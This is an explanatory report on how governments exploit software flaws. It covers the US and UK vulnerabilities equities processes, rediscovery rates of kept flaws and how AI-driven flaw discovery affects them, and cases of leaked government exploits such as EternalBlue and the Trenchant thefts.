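# Government use of software vulnerabilities, and what AI changes for surveillance access and lawful intercept

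## How states use software flaws to gain access

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police get into phones, computers and networks partly by exploiting software flaws. They do this to read encrypted messages, copy files, and sometimes disrupt an adversary's systems. A suspect's phone usually runs the same software as everybody else's, so a flaw that gives the state access to it can also leave other people's phones vulnerable, a problem that tapping one telephone line does not raise.

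### From a mistake to its repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its design that lets someone do something the maker did not intend. In *Lawful Hacking*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014) illustrate one common kind with a paper form. A clerk copies in a name that is too long for its box, and the end runs over into the part of the form meant for official use only.

Suppose the form is an application for a visitor's pass, and a word in the official part decides who gets in. The clerks' instructions don't cover long names, and that omission is the vulnerability. It may do no harm for years, since ordinary names fit. Then a visitor notices it and makes up a name just long enough that its last letters land in the official part and spell "admit". The made-up name is an exploit, a working tool that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access. The gap is a zero-day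 for as long as the office does not know of it or has had no time to close it. The term means that a software maker has had zero days to fix a flaw.

Modern devices have layers of protection, so an attacker may have to exploit several flaws in sequence. Security researchers call such a sequence an exploit chain, and if any step fails, so does the whole attack. For example, a web browser often runs in a "sandbox", a confined space with few privileges. An intruder who takes over the browser may need a second exploit to get out of the sandbox and a third to control the rest of the device. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), reports that several of the chains discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws.

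Sooner or later, someone reports the vulnerability and the developer releases a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability once it is installed. Devices without the patch remain open to the old attack, and anyone who studies the patch can work out how that attack worked.

Software makers have never managed to stop making such mistakes. A complex program has too many possible paths to test them all, and Bellovin and colleagues note that a program twice as long has more than twice as many bugs. They conclude that usable flaws will always exist, and their case for letting police use them rests on that conclusion.

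### Three routes to a suspect's messages

The oldest way to gain access is lawful intercept, the legally authorised copying of communications through a facility that the provider must maintain. Officers used to attach tape recorders to telephone wires. Digital networks made that impractical, and since 1994 a US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), has required telephone carriers to build intercept facilities into their networks.

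In lawful hacking, police with legal authority exploit vulnerabilities in a device or service instead of going through the provider. If they get into the phone at either end of a conversation, they can read what its owner reads.

Mandated access is a legal duty on a provider to keep protected data readable for the state. Critics call it a backdoor. James Comey, then director of the FBI, rejected that word in *Going Dark* (2014). He asked for a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, and argued that engineers could best deal with the security risks by planning for interception at the design stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) offers little support for that argument, noting that access through a key adds a potential vulnerability no matter who holds the key, and that researchers have yet to show how to build a system that allows access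 only in lawful circumstances.

End-to-end encryption upset the balance between these routes. Many email and cloud companies encrypt their customers' data but keep a key, so a warrant served on the company still produces readable text. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it carries and an intercept there yields only scrambled text.

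End-to-end encryption is decades old, but few people used it until WhatsApp announced in late 2014 that it would be on by default. Around the same time, Apple and Google moved to encrypt the contents of phones by default, so that even the companies could not unlock them. As a result, officials could no longer count on a warrant or subpoena to get stored communications from the companies that handled them, according to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026), a history and critique of the encryption dispute. The readable text was now on the devices, so an agency that wanted it had to get into a device, either with the phone in hand or over the network.

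Some of the strongest opponents of mandated access accept this shift. Bellovin and colleagues prefer hacking under strict rules because it uses flaws that exist anyway, while a mandate would add new ones to every copy of a product. They also expect hacking to be harder to use against a whole population.

### What officials mean by "going dark"

"Going dark" is officials' phrase for losing access to communications they are legally entitled to read. In *Going Dark*, her February 2011 testimony to Congress, the FBI's general counsel, Caproni (2011), described a widening gap between the authority to intercept communications and the practical ability to do so. She attributed it mainly to internet services that had never built an interception facility. In a 2009 case, agents investigating child prostitution had enough evidence to seek a wiretap on a social networking site but did not apply, because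 the site had no way to carry it out. Encryption was not the original complaint, and Caproni told the committee that solving the problem would not require fundamental changes in encryption technology.

In October 2014, FBI Director James Comey warned that default encryption would close off access to both "data in motion", such as calls and live chats, and "data at rest" on devices.

The privacy scholar Peter Swire had already answered the "going dark" slogan with a rival one in *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'* (2012). He granted that agencies cannot decipher strongly encrypted messages they intercept, but weighed that loss against all the other data they can now collect from people's digital lives.

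The best regular measure of how much access investigators lose to encryption comes from the American courts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps that federal and state judges authorised. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of them, about 30 per cent, and could not read the messages in 486. According to the Congressional Research Service, they encountered it in 472 of 2,101 wiretaps in 2023, or about 22 per cent.

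These numbers probably understate how often encryption hinders investigations. Prosecutors sent in no data on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, and the statistics omit cases like the one from 2009, where nobody applied. However, police may still solve a case when they cannot read a wiretap, and the courts do not record how often this happens. Officials have also overstated the problem. The FBI said for a time that it could not open about 7,500 phones and, as Monteiro recounts, later cut the figure to between one and two thousand.

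### Who uses exploits, and under what authority

Foreign intelligence services try to learn what other governments and groups can do and intend to do. In the United States, their basic charter is *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which covers the "activities, capabilities, plans, and intentions" of foreign powers, organisations and persons. US agencies do much of this work abroad under the president's authority, without a judge's order for each target, though the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives a special court a role in some kinds of collection. Intelligence services have good reason to keep their methods secret, and they can do so for years because they rarely need to show their evidence to anyone outside government.

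Armed forces want to disrupt or damage an adversary's systems, and may want to read its messages too. Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* cites a provision in the defence act for 2019 that lets US Cyber Command act abroad to "disrupt, defeat, and deter" continuing campaigns of cyberattack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Around the 2018 midterm elections, the command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. Such access often has to be in place well before anyone decides to use it, which gives military planners a reason to hold on to flaws they are not yet using.

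Police need evidence about particular people that will stand up in court. To wiretap a telephone in an American criminal case, investigators must show a judge probable cause that the target is involved in one of a list of serious crimes, and that other methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. The order lapses after 30 days unless a judge renews it. British law treats state hacking as a separate power called "equipment interference". The UK government's *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* (2025) covers both targeted and bulk operations, and the Scottish Government's *Equipment interference code of practice* acknowledges that more complex targeted operations may exploit existing software vulnerabilities to take control of a device. Police also face a problem that spies mostly avoid, because a defence lawyer may ask how they got the evidence, and a full answer could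 reveal the flaw.

Many of these users buy their exploits. Commercial spyware, meaning intrusion tools that private companies sell to governments, has spread the capability well beyond states that could develop it themselves. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, they could link 42 to a kind of user, including 18 to spyware vendors and their customers and 15 to state espionage groups. It was the first year in which vendors and their customers accounted for more of the linked zero-days than state espionage groups did. The count covers only detected attacks, so it probably misses the most careful operators.

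### Why zero-days are only part of state access

A zero-day is expensive to find, and each use risks exposing it. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) reports on a rare public talk given that January by Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Joyce said state hackers do not use zero-days very often, because against big corporate networks there are "so many more vectors that are easier, less risky, and more productive". These include flaws for which the network's owner has not installed an available patch, and administrators' passwords left in scripts. NSA testers who returned to a network two years after reporting its weaknesses would find many of them still open. Joyce also maintained that the agency held very few zero-days, and that an outside committee reviewed each new one under the equities process,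 which officials use to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

The last claim deserves some caution, because the head of a hacking unit has an interest in playing down its secret stock of flaws. The rest is easier to believe, because defenders can check for the weakness themselves. It applies best to large organisations, where one careless employee among thousands is enough to let an attacker in. A careful person's up-to-date phone offers fewer openings, which may be why spyware vendors concentrate their zero-days on phones and browsers.

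Bellovin and colleagues propose that police report every flaw to the software's maker as soon as they find it, and use it until it is patched. Because makers need time to write a patch and users take longer still to install it, the researchers expect police to have enough working tools at any time. How well the scheme would work depends on this delay, which automatic updates shorten.

States can also obtain data that companies hold and can read. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) lists cloud backups, technical help from industry and metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where) among the alternatives open to police, alongside password cracking and hacking. For intelligence gathering, Section 702 of FISA allows the US government to compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026)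 from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, puts the number of targets at 349,823 in 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier. No public figure for state hacking is nearly as large.

Comey replied that such sources fall short where they are most needed, because metadata does not contain what people said and the suspects with the most to hide are the most likely to switch off cloud backups. His argument is fair for the hardest targets but weaker for ordinary cases, in which people leave their settings alone.

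### Access against security

When a state keeps a software flaw secret to exploit it, the flaw stays open in every copy of the software, including those in its own hospitals and ministries and on its citizens' phones. Reporting the flaw protects people once they install the patch, but the state can't limit the patch to people it isn't targeting, so it also loses its way into the devices of targets who install it.

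Schneier (2016) writes in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that security experts almost uniformly favour disclosing and repairing flaws. Supporters of keeping some flaws secret argue that some investigations would fail without them, and that fixing one flaw among thousands does little for anyone's safety. The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how often a second party independently finds it, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, the flaw exposes the public to little beyond the agency that holds it, but if it is common, a foreign service or criminal group may already be using the same flaw. Disclosure also carries a risk, because a published patch shows attackers the flaw, which remains in every device whose owner has not updated. Charrier and colleagues see the interval between disclosure and widespread attack shrinking.

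An exploit adds to the danger posed by the flaw itself, because anyone who steals it gets a working tool, while someone who only learns of the flaw still has to build one. Monteiro raises this risk in arguing against those who prefer government hacking to mandated access, and adds that public spending on hacking tools supports a market that pays people to keep flaws from software makers. Bellovin and colleagues acknowledge that exploits could escape and propose managing the risk with technical controls and oversight. Governments' past record is better evidence than theory of whether they can keep such tools to themselves.

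Finding software flaws has depended on scarce experts who read code and test programs, but AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, can now do part of that work. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to find flaws and build exploits faster, and vendors to use it to find and patch flaws before anyone exploits them. If many parties search the same code with similar models, they should find the same flaws more often, and a flaw kept secret should lose its value sooner. It is less clear whether vendors can patch flaws as fast as AI finds them, or whether the supply of flaws, which Bellovin and colleagues thought permanent, will eventually run low.

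## The US process for keeping or disclosing flaws

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a US agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker is supposed to consult other agencies on whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. In Washington, "equities" are the interests that different parts of government have in a decision. For example, the NSA may want a flaw left unfixed so it can hack a foreign ministry's network, while the Department of Homeland Security wants it fixed to protect American hospitals. Officials have published the rules for settling such disputes but very little about the results.

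### How the process began

US agencies have used software flaws offensively since at least the 1990s, according to OODA Loop, a security analysis site. For years the NSA's director made the final decision on whether to keep a flaw secret. Secrecy caused little conflict in the earlier days of electronic spying, because adversaries such as the Soviet Union had their own communications technology, and a weakness in it put no Americans at risk. Once spies, their targets and the public all bought the same operating systems and routers, keeping a flaw secret also left Americans vulnerable to it.

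In 2010 the U.S. government drew up the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (released in 2015), a charter for joint decisions about whether to keep or disclose flaws. It applied to flaws that agencies or their contractors found and to those that companies or foreign allies reported to the government. It covered hardware as well as software, including the systems that control industrial plants.

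Agencies did not follow the process for its first three years. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day for *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that its reviews never reached the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. In January 2014 Obama made disclosure the default, so an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret had to argue for it, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a study by Jason Healey of Columbia University and a class of graduate students.

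The public learned of the process that April because of a flaw called Heartbleed. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a software library that websites use to encrypt traffic, and it let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The mistake had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and had exploited it. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the report rested on two anonymous sources. The NSA and ODNI both denied it, and ODNI said the intelligence agencies had heard of Heartbleed only when everyone else did. To support its denial, ODNI revealed that the VEP existed and called it "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws.

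Public evidence does not show who was right. If Bloomberg's account is correct, the NSA must have spotted the mistake almost as soon as programmers introduced it, which is possible, but two unnamed sources are thin support for that claim. ODNI's reassurance was also incomplete, because ODNI did not mention that agencies had neglected the process it cited for years.

The White House published a revised charter in November 2017, a few months after attackers used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit, to cause damage around the world. The new charter put the National Security Council in charge. The 2010 charter had stressed the government's own interests, but the new one gives priority to the public's interest and the security of critical systems, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

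### One flaw's path through the review

Suppose an NSA researcher finds a flaw that lets an outsider take control of a popular office router without a password. A foreign ministry that the agency watches relies on this router, as do several thousand American clinics and small businesses.

The NSA sends a description of the flaw to the VEP's secretariat and recommends keeping it secret. The NSA also runs the secretariat, so it would be processing its own request. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board, which include the CIA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Those agencies then have five days to say whether disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. Homeland Security objects to secrecy because it helps protect the clinics. The CIA backs the NSA because it has an interest in the same ministry.

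An annex to the 2017 charter lists the questions they should discuss. Many concern defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would produce a patch that users would install. For the router, most of the answers favour disclosure, although small clinics are slow to update their equipment. Others concern the flaw's value to spies, police and the armed forces. The NSA would have to explain what it expects to learn from the ministry and whether it has another way in. The board also considers how American companies would react if they found out that the government had known about the flaw, and how disclosure or secrecy would affect relations with allies.

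The charter has no formula for combining the answers, and Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable one exists. She said Microsoft might know how many direct customers run a piece of faulty code, but it struggles to count the medical devices and banking machines that other companies have built it into. A committee of officials with a few days to decide is unlikely to measure the danger better than the software's maker can.

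If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes. Besides full disclosure or full secrecy, it can choose to warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies may use the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means", which the rules do not explain. If the board let the NSA keep the router flaw but restricted its use to the ministry, that limit would reduce the harm the NSA might do with it, but the clinics would remain as exposed to everyone else as before.

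The board must review its decision after a year. If the government learns sooner that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the same flaw, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. Suppose that eight months after the decision, a clinic calls in investigators after a break-in, and they find that the attackers used the flaw. The board votes to disclose, and the NSA has seven business days to tell the router's maker. The maker then has to write a patch, which the clinics have to install.

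This emergency rule is the main protection for the public while a flaw is secret, and it works only if somebody notices the attack. A foreign intelligence service that quietly copies a clinic's files may go unnoticed, unlike a criminal gang that locks them.

### Flaws that never reach the board

Agencies can also obtain flaws that the board never reviews. The main exemption covers flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement. A seller who plans to offer the same flaw to other customers has good reason to insist on such an agreement, since a patch would destroy the flaw's value. The board therefore has no say over some of the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have already. Flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. Agencies must still report each exempt flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have withheld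 from review.

The practical argument for exempting purchases is that some sellers would otherwise sell to somebody else instead of the US government, and the flaw would stay open anyway. But the exemption also lets an agency avoid review by choosing its contract terms. In 2016, for example, the FBI used a tool to open a dead attacker's iPhone. Healey thought the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw the tool exploited, but the bureau had bought the tool from an outside seller.

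The 2017 charter also leaves out badly configured equipment and the misuse of ordinary features. This exclusion is sensible because the maker often has nothing to patch, but it leaves out much of what Rob Joyce said state hackers rely on. Soghoian thinks the process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption either.

### What the official numbers leave out

For years the government gave only a percentage for how many flaws it disclosed. In 2015 the NSA said that it had told American technology firms about more than 90 per cent of the most serious flaws it found. Current and former officials told reporters that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them, according to The Japan Times (2015). Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director, later put the historic share at "around 90 percent, or a little better" at a public discussion reported by Pindrop,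 a security company.

Because the total number of flaws is unknown, the disclosure rate is little help in estimating the size of the stockpile. Keeping ten per cent could mean keeping five flaws out of 50 or 500 out of 5,000. The rate also counts every flaw equally. An agency could disclose nine minor flaws in obscure products, keep one in the world's most popular phone, and truthfully claim a disclosure rate of 90 per cent. The flaws that agencies keep are probably more serious than average, since agencies have most reason to argue for keeping those that give them the most access.

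Senator Ron Wyden published the first actual count of disclosed flaws near the end of the Biden administration. It was in a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public through the VEP in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The law also requires ODNI to report how many of the disclosed flaws makers patched. ODNI said the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

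If the 90 per cent rate held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures would imply about 32 reviews and three flaws kept. At three a year, the board would have needed more than three years to accumulate the 10 older flaws it reconsidered and released. So either the board released much of its stock in 2023, or it had been keeping more than three flaws a year. The public figures fit both explanations, because the appendix does not give the number of flaws kept, how long the 10 had been secret, or why the board changed its mind. Zero Day observes that if outsiders had started exploiting the 10 flaws, the public could have learned something from that about how often other parties find the government's flaws.

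ODNI gives Congress's intelligence committees a fuller, classified report, which must include how many flaws were submitted and how many were exempted from review. An aide to Wyden complained that the public still cannot tell how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them.

In an outside estimate presented at the Def Con hacker conference in August 2016, Healey put the NSA's stockpile at dozens of flaws, based on interviews, public documents and budget figures (Fortune, 2016). Most of his audience guessed hundreds, and he had expected hundreds himself. He expressed only "moderate" confidence in the estimate, but it agrees with Joyce's statement that the NSA held very few. Both date from before AI tools could search for flaws at scale.

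Agencies sometimes disclose obviously valuable flaws. In January 2020 the NSA warned Microsoft about a severe flaw in Windows and accepted public credit for doing so. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* treats the praise that followed with some suspicion. This is reasonable, because an agency can choose which of its disclosures to publicise.

### The British version

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its own equities process in November 2018. Like the US process, it starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, tries to agree on each flaw and refers disputes to an Equity Board. The reviewers consider whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it, and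 how much danger it poses to British users. They reconsider each retained flaw at least once a year.

In Britain, the decision stays closer to the intelligence agencies than it does in the US. Other departments have no permanent seats on the board and join when it wants them. However, an outsider, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees how the process works. The commissioner is a senior judge who supervises state surveillance, and the role has no American equivalent. GCHQ's outline of the process didn't include a count of flaws kept or disclosed, so the British public knows even less about the results than the American public does.

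### How long does a kept flaw stay private?

How much it harms the clinics when the NSA keeps a flaw secret depends largely on the rate of rediscovery, which is how often someone else independently finds the same flaw. Two research teams published rather different estimates of this rate in 2017.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained rare data from a private group of exploit developers, which they code-named BUSBY. The data covered 207 exploits that the group developed between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. The researchers checked whether the flaw underlying each exploit had since become public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stock within a year, and that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its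 public disclosure.

The flaws' lifespans varied widely around the average. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reported that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Almost 40 per cent were still unknown to the public at the time of the study. Ablon and Bogart found no features that predicted a long or short life, which makes it harder for a review board to estimate how long a particular flaw will stay private.

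Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the records of software makers instead. They collected more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and looked for flaws that more than one person had found. Their first version, from July, put the share rediscovered within a year at 15 to 20 per cent, and at up to 23 per cent for Android, according to Sophos's news site, Naked Security. Their October revision lowered the numbers, giving 12.7 per cent for the whole set, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. People who cite the study often repeat the July range, even though the researchers replaced it. The October figure is a total for flaws recorded over different periods, so it is not strictly an annual rate.

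Much of the gap between the two studies comes from differences in how their flaws were found. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the makers of heavily examined products, some of which pay rewards for such reports. Many people search the same code, and the easiest flaws to find attract the most duplicate reports. The RAND flaws came from specialists who wanted working exploits and had good reason to look where others were not looking. The two teams also detected second discoveries differently. A software maker sees a duplicate report even if the public never does, whereas Ablon and Bogart could count a flaw as rediscovered only after it became public.

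A government's stock of flaws probably looks more like the RAND sample. But neither study could detect cases where a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret, which is the kind of rediscovery a review board has most reason to fear. Both rediscovery rates are therefore likely to be too low for this danger.

If others rediscover a share *r* of flaws each year, a given flaw has a 1 − *r* chance of staying private for one year and a (1 − *r*)^*t* chance of staying private for *t* years. At 20 per cent a year, for example, the router flaw has an 80 per cent chance of staying private for one year and a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of staying private for two.

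| Rediscovered each year | Still private after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 75% | 56% | about 12 years |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% | 20% | about 4 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | about 3 years |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 1 year |

The risk adds up across a stockpile. If an agency held 50 flaws, others would find about three of them in the first year at the RAND rate, and ten at a rate of 20 per cent. In the July version of their paper, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's holdings. They suggested that flaws the US government kept secret and others rediscovered might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That figure depends on a guess about the size of the stockpile. It also depends on enough of the rediscoverers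 being attackers, and many of the people in their data were reporting flaws so that makers could fix them.

Exploit chains stop working sooner than single flaws because a chain fails when any one of its flaws becomes unusable. If each of three flaws has an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming unusable within a year, the chain has about an even chance of lasting 12 months.

The formula is only a rough guide, even to RAND's own data. At a steady 5.7 per cent a year, 92 per cent of flaws would still be private after 18 months, but only 75 per cent of those in the RAND sample were. The spread of lifetimes that Ablon and Bogart found corresponds to a loss of roughly 14 to 17 per cent a year, which is close to the estimates from *Taking Stock*. Part of the difference may come from flaws that disappeared for reasons other than rediscovery, such as a new version of a program that happened to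 remove the faulty code. An agency planning an operation should care about every kind of loss, but the risk to the public depends on how often somebody dangerous finds the flaw.

### What AI may change in the arithmetic

All these rates come from a time when people did the searching, and the formula assumes that the rate stays the same from year to year, which no longer looks true. By 13 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been made public in 2026, over double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaws people find.

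More discoveries do not necessarily lead to more rediscoveries, because most of the 100,000 may be flaws that no agency ever held or wanted. But if twice as much searching doubled the risk of rediscovery for each flaw in the RAND sample, half of them would be rediscovered in about six years instead of twelve.

The formula also treats each flaw's discovery as independent of the others', and AI may undermine that assumption too. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, a newly released model could expose a large part of an agency's stock in one week. Discoveries already tended to cluster before AI. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. Some bug hunters who use AI now describe duplicate reports arriving within days, though these accounts are anecdotal.

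AI also has an effect in the other direction. The formula gives every flaw the same chance of discovery, but AI will presumably find the easy ones first. A flaw that several strong models miss when they search the code may be unusually well hidden, and an agency could test its own stock this way. The board might then learn something about which flaws will last. Ablon and Bogart could not predict this from their data. The agency would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

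The harm to the public also depends on who finds the flaw first. If the router's maker finds it with AI and patches it, the NSA loses its access and the clinics become safer. If a criminal finds it first, the NSA keeps its access for a while, but the clinics are at risk of attack. In both cases, a higher rediscovery rate makes a secret flaw less valuable to the agency.

### Keep, disclose or replace the process

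One argument for keeping some flaws is the intelligence they provide. When he introduced the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, Joyce argued that agencies need certain flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). He was defending a practice he had recently run, but the argument does not depend on his word, because agencies have few other ways into the systems of a careful, well-equipped adversary.

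A second argument for keeping a flaw secret is that if the United States discloses one its adversaries have not found, they can patch their own systems while keeping any flaws that only they know about. Technology Decisions reports this reasoning from the RAND study. It holds only when the adversary does not know about the flaw. If both sides know about it, disclosure makes it less useful to both and also protects American users. Lawfare pointed out that when flaws are long-lived and rarely rediscovered, even a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock.

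Herr drew the opposite conclusion from his higher rates, telling CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine the ones they keep more aggressively. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* compares the problem to stocking a supermarket, where bread needs replacing far more often than salted herring. If AI shortens the useful life of long-lasting flaws, an agency has to find new ones constantly just to keep the access it has. That might push it to hoard more flaws, but it might also make each one easier to give up if AI can soon supply another.

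In September 2026, Healey and Daniel, in *After the Flood*, called for the United States to move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). They argue that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations because of the flood of flaws coming from AI. Their criticism carries weight because Daniel was Obama's cybersecurity adviser when the White House revived the process, and Healey has studied it for a decade. They treat state hacking as something most governments do, and they recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws too dangerous to keep from the software's maker.

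The timetable alone suggests that the board would struggle under the present rules. Annual review makes sense at the RAND rate, at which others learn of about one flaw in 18 each year. If the rate reached 50 per cent, others would know of half the stock before its first review. To hold the risk between reviews at the old level, the board would have to reconsider every flaw about every three months at a rate of 20 per cent, and about once a month at 50 per cent. Meanwhile, new submissions would accumulate, and experts from several agencies would argue over each one. The security specialists Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, called the process "ill-equipped" for its technical and operational questions years before AI added to the load.

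A replacement process could put an expiry date on each secret, after which the flaw would automatically be reported to the product's maker unless an agency made a new case for keeping it. It could also require a much stronger case for secrecy when most of the public uses the product. Either rule would save time, though agencies would lose some flaws that a slower review might have let them keep. Faster reporting also helps less when companies can't keep up with the repairs. Reporting a thousand flaws to a company that can fix fifty a month leaves most of them open, with more people aware of them.

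The government is also building a separate channel for flaws that AI finds. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House created by executive order and the Treasury helps manage. Gold Eagle is meant to share information about flaws so that people can deal with them, but it also means the government learns of more flaws before patches exist. The 2010 charter for keeping or disclosing flaws covered those that companies reported to the government, so it matters whether reports to Gold Eagle can enter that process. A company has a reason not to report a flaw if it suspects the government might exploit it before a patch is ready.

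Congress could settle some of this by statute. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law review article, recounts Congress's failed attempts to write the process into law. Only the duty to report to Congress is statutory, and the rest is policy that a president can change after notifying the intelligence committees. When the Trump administration took office promising more offensive hacking, Healey described this danger to Zero Day, saying he could easily imagine a new default under which agencies keep a flaw unless somebody gives them a reason to disclose it.

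## Government exploits that were leaked, stolen or sold

Others can obtain a flaw that a government keeps secret by rediscovering it, or by stealing or buying the finished exploit. The risk of theft or sale depends on how well agencies and their suppliers guard their exploits. Three episodes have become public in some detail. The origin of the tools is well established in two of them, and the third involved an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna, which probably also began as a US government tool.

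### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit that gave attackers access to Windows computers on a network. The agency kept the flaw from Microsoft and used it in its own operations, according to iVerify (2026), a company that sells phone security. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering hacking tools that it said came from the NSA. Microsoft patched the flaw used by the EternalBlue exploit on 14 March 2017. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

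Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer by itself. It locked the files on more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, demanded payment, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June and spread through the networks of multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Its victims had no way to get their data back, although it looked like a ransom scheme. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

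Estimates of the damage are rough. Wired's 2018 history of NotPetya estimated that WannaCry cost between $4 billion and $8 billion, and reported a White House assessment that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. Britain's health department estimated that WannaCry cost the National Health Service £92 million. EternalBlue did not cause all of this damage, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to spread, including to some patched computers.

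The NSA almost certainly built EternalBlue. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said publicly in May 2017 that the exploit had come from the agency, which matches the former officials' account. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the exploit. They may have broken into the agency, had help from an insider, or found the tools on a computer that NSA hackers had used in an operation, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

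### The Trenchant thefts

Far more is known about Peter Williams, because he confessed. Williams, an Australian, worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025). He later became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days and builds exploits for them. Zero Day reports that Trenchant sells these exploits to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

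Williams's scheme began in April 2022, according to the court's statement of the offence as described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). He opened an email account under the name "John Taylor", approached a Russian broker and signed a contract for about $240,000. He later signed a separate contract for each tool. The broker generally paid after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A December 2023 contract promised him $2 million, in line with a price the broker had advertised that September.

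Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. This protected the code from outsiders, but Williams was allowed to use the network, and he carried the code out on a portable drive.

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the company learned that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. It opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The inquiry concluded that the network had not been compromised, except that a former employee had improperly gone online from an isolated device. Prosecutors say Williams stood by when the company fired a subordinate over the thefts. In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, he sold the Russians another tool for $500,000. He confessed in August, when agents confronted him with the evidence.

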